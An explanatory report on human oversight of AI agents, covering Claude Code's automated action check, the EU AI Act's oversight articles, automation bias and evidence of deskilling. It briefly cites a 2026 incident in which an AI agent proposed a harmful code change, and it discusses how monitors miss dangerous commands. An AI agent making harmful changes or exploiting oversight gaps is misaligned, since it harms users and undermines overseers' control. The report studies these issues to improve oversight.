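In the version Anthropic describes, the agent can read files and edit those in the project without a check, because programmers can review and undo the edits. For most other actions, including most shell commands, a model checks the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

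Users now exercise more of their control before the work starts. They can configure the check to trust certain websites and storage systems and to always block certain actions. This replaces many small decisions with a few that deserve more thought, though Yan's participants were reluctant to make such decisions in advance.

Anthropic still advises careful human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a company's customers depend on, and says the check does not replace it. This is sensible, because a miss rate of 11% may be acceptable for a scratch folder but not for a customer database. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

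But if auto mode's check wrongly classifies such a change as safe, no prompt appears and the user can't review the change until afterwards. Users who want to follow the advice therefore have to recognise a high-stakes task before it begins and switch to manual approval. They then need the time and information to examine each action, or they may approve it as readily as the paid testers did.

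## The EU AI Act's human oversight rule and the limits of overseers

Claude Code's users can choose how closely to supervise it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 will make human oversight compulsory for "high-risk" AI systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex I covers AI systems built into regulated products such as lifts and toys, and Annex III lists sensitive uses. Employment is one of these uses, according to *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary from SCL, a society for technology lawyers. A tool that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, while a coding agent that fixes a failing test normally isn't.

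### What the rule requires

The Act divides the work between the provider, which puts the system on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results
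- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

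The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it seems to present a risk, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. The deployer decides how to organise its staff, and neither article limits how many cases one person may oversee.

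Article 14 requires people to confirm an output only when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data. The deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Other high-risk systems can act without this confirmation, as long as the overseer can step in.

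### When it applies

Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet, because the European Parliament and Council postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the deadline for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for the products in Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the EU's Official Journal published the change on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of the old deadlines.

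A system on the market before its deadline has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, so some systems may never have to. The provider may also keep selling new units of the same model. A company that launches an applicant-ranking tool in November 2027 could sell that version for years without meeting Article 14, although regular updates might end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

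The amendment also weakens the more general duty of providers and deployers to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They now only have to take measures to support that knowledge. Article 26 still requires the overseers of high-risk systems to be competent and trained.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for a job, a tool ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 20. Article 14 doesn't prescribe an interface, but this one would probably have to show the following:

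| The recruiter must be able to | The interface would have to show |
|---|---|
| Understand the tool's limits | The kinds of jobs and applicants the provider tested it on, with error rates for different groups |
| Notice anomalies | Warnings about unusual applications and CVs the tool couldn't fully read |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A reminder that rankings can be wrong, and some applications without their ranks, so that the recruiter judges them first |
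| Interpret the ranking | What the score measures (perhaps only similarity to past employees), what affected it, and how close the 20th and 21st applicants are |
| Override it | A control for moving applicants up or down that is as quick to use as accepting the ranking |
| Stop it | A button that halts the ranking and holds back any rejection emails |

Even then, the recruiter could notice a weak applicant in the top 20 but not a strong one in 250th place, just as Thunderbird's users can't correct a message they never see in the junk folder. The tool could therefore also show the recruiter 20 random applications from the other 380. If 10 of those 380 applicants are strong, the sample has a 42% chance of including at least one. Over five such vacancies, the chance rises to 94%, so the recruiter would probably discover the problem eventually, though too late for most of the applicants.

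The employer still has to supply a recruiter who understands the job, has time to read the applications, and won't get into trouble for departing from the ranking.

### Awareness is hard to enforce

In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act makes providers too responsible for automation bias and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause that bias. For example, a provider can display a warning, but the employer decides whether a recruiter has ten minutes or an afternoon to review 20 applications. Awareness of the risks may not help much anyway. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely than others to approve agents' actions without close review.

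Effective oversight is also hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle oversight requirements. An inspector can press the stop button to check that it works, but can't see whether the recruiter is thinking about the system's output.

Planting known errors would provide some of the evidence that *Humanwashing* demands. If the employer plants 20 badly misranked applications and the recruiter catches 12, the catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 36% to 81%. Article 14 also sets no minimum catch rate.

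### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues think that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities it depends on. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An overseer needs attention, an understanding of what the system is doing, and skill in the underlying task.
2. Agents produce more plans, tool calls and results than a person can follow.
3. Long use of automation weakens people's attention, understanding and skill.
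4. Overseeing agents therefore makes people worse at overseeing them.

They trace this to *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. It argues that the more a system can do, the less its operator practises the task and follows the situation. The operator is then least prepared for the rare failures when a person is most needed.

Part of this irony would remain even if nobody's skills declined. Someone who reviews 200 cases a week sees 20 errors from a model with 90% accuracy, but only two from a model with 99% accuracy. An overseer needs more skill to improve on the better model but has fewer errors to learn from.

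Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread to the model. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on their approvals would lead the model to produce more such output. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and don't measure it.

### Can people follow what agents do?

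The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is true of a coding agent that works for an hour, but less so of many other agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened. A person can usually follow ten steps. (Companies may have kept the runs short for this reason.)

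People also choose how closely to follow an AI's work. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. This is often sensible, but their attention also drifted while agents worked, and sometimes they didn't notice at the time that they were checking less. Some kept prompting and approving but cared only whether the final result worked.

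These self-reports don't measure how many errors got through. The closest measurement comes from Anthropic's paid testers, who refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as their sessions went on. This fits the third premise as it applies to attention, but it doesn't show a lasting loss, since the testers might have recovered after a break.

### Do people lose skill?

The best evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where software can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. They measured how often doctors found at least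 one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with such software. They counted how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. (The two measures differ, so only changes within a column are comparable.)

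| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | – | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, once doctors had used it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors' rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The Polish study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. The Norwegian study found no significant change between the first and last periods for either group.

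The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian confidence interval for experienced doctors is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in the Polish study. Those doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and had little reason to lose skill. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software, but that would be little help to an overseer whose system is always on.

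One study found a worrying loss in experienced doctors' ability to find growths without AI, and another study of the same ability was too small to rule out a similar loss. This ability should affect how many growths doctors find that the software misses, but neither study counted those.

The risk for beginners is that they may never acquire the skill, and the evidence for this is also mixed. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than those who had trained without it, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

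### Randomised experiments on unaided performance

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, provide stronger evidence of cause and effect, but on a less relevant task. In their second experiment, which recruited 667 people, participants solved fraction problems for about 15 minutes. Half had a GPT-5 assistant that already knew the answers. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 71% of them, compared with 77% for the others. (An earlier experiment found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its method of excluding participants probably exaggerated the difference.)

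Among people who had the assistant, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The two groups had scored about the same on a pretest, but they chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain the result.

The experiment shows that a short period of help can make people perform worse immediately afterwards, but not that they lose a skill they have had for years. Participants also didn't have to check the assistant's answers, and checking might preserve more skill than copying.

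Other studies provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't, but participants chose whether to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who also appeared on the team lists of two elite competitions that ban AI. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but Liu and colleagues list it among the studies with small samples.

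*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) accepts that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Controlled experiments are too small to show this, and companies' usage data record what people produce with AI but not what they can do without it. Mitchell and colleagues' claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is therefore a reasonable worry stated too confidently. Most of the evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task, and very little concerns people who oversee it.

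### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues call their remedies cognitive scaffolding. Some are for developers to build into the software and others are for employers to organise.

**Deliberate pauses** make the overseer think before approving. The software might prompt the overseer to give their own view before it shows the agent's recommendation, or to answer "What evidence would change your mind?" This remedy has the best experimental support, but the results are mixed. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on meals, forcing people to think made them follow wrong advice less often but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

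**Interfaces that restore context** help someone who has looked away catch up. For example, an agent could finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together. The evidence here is only the association that Wu and colleagues found between inspecting diffs and reviewing risky actions closely.

Software can also save people's attention by choosing which cases they need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would have missed this difference in the amount of review required.

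Breaks and rotation should help if the problem is fatigue. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so rest alone wouldn't be enough. Alternating between work with and without AI might also preserve skill, which breaks can't do.

**Practice without the system** is one proposed remedy for skill loss. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* suggests that clinicians regularly handle some cases with the AI off, both to practise and to measure what they can still do. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough. Its doctors performed an average of 34 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after the software arrived. If their skill fell, that much practice didn't prevent the decline, though they might have lost more skill without it.

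Employers can use planted errors to decide when an overseer needs a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff performance.

They also recommend that the overseer shouldn't be someone who benefits from approving the output. A programmer who wants a test fixed quickly does benefit, and so does a recruiter with a target for filling vacancies. An independent reviewer can help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a 2026 case in which a human reviewer outside the institute refused an AI agent's harmful code change.

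### The case for less human review

Some critics would rather have software do more of the checking. The automated check caught far more of the dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid testers did, and it is unaffected by fatigue and easier to expand. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands. If 1,000 agents each ask for ten approvals a day, and each approval takes 20 seconds, a company needs seven full-time reviewers. If each approval takes two minutes, it needs about 42.

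Mitchell and colleagues reply to a stronger claim, that human oversight will become unnecessary once developers have aligned AI systems with human goals. They say that nobody has shown such alignment is possible, and that training on human preferences can't be relied on if users prefer confident, agreeable answers. This is a fair reply to that claim, but it doesn't answer the case for having a separate model review each action. Their own remedies include automated checks for properties that don't require judgement. The remaining disagreement is about which decisions require judgement, and a better checking model will reduce the number that do.

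The other objection is that people avoid checks that slow them down. Many Claude Code users already switch off the permission prompts, and more pauses could lead others to do the same. An overseer who switches off a demanding check has less protection than one who keeps an easy check on. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Employers could forbid staff to switch the checks off, but staff could still click through them, especially if they fear falling behind. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said, "If we do not use AI tools, we will be behind".

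It also matters which steps a tool makes harder. In the logic-puzzle experiment, the researchers randomly varied the cost of asking the AI for help, and people used it more when the cost was low. A small obstacle to delegating a task can therefore keep people in practice, while the same obstacle to checking the result would discourage checking. The recruiter's tool could prompt the recruiter for a first impression of a few applications before showing their ranks, but let the recruiter open any application, or move it up the list, with one click.

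Article 14 leaves room for much automated review, because it requires people to confirm each output only for biometric identification. But people must still be able to oversee the system effectively. If a second model checks the ranking of job applicants, someone also has to find out what that model misses, and a recruiter who sees only the cases it flags can't do that.
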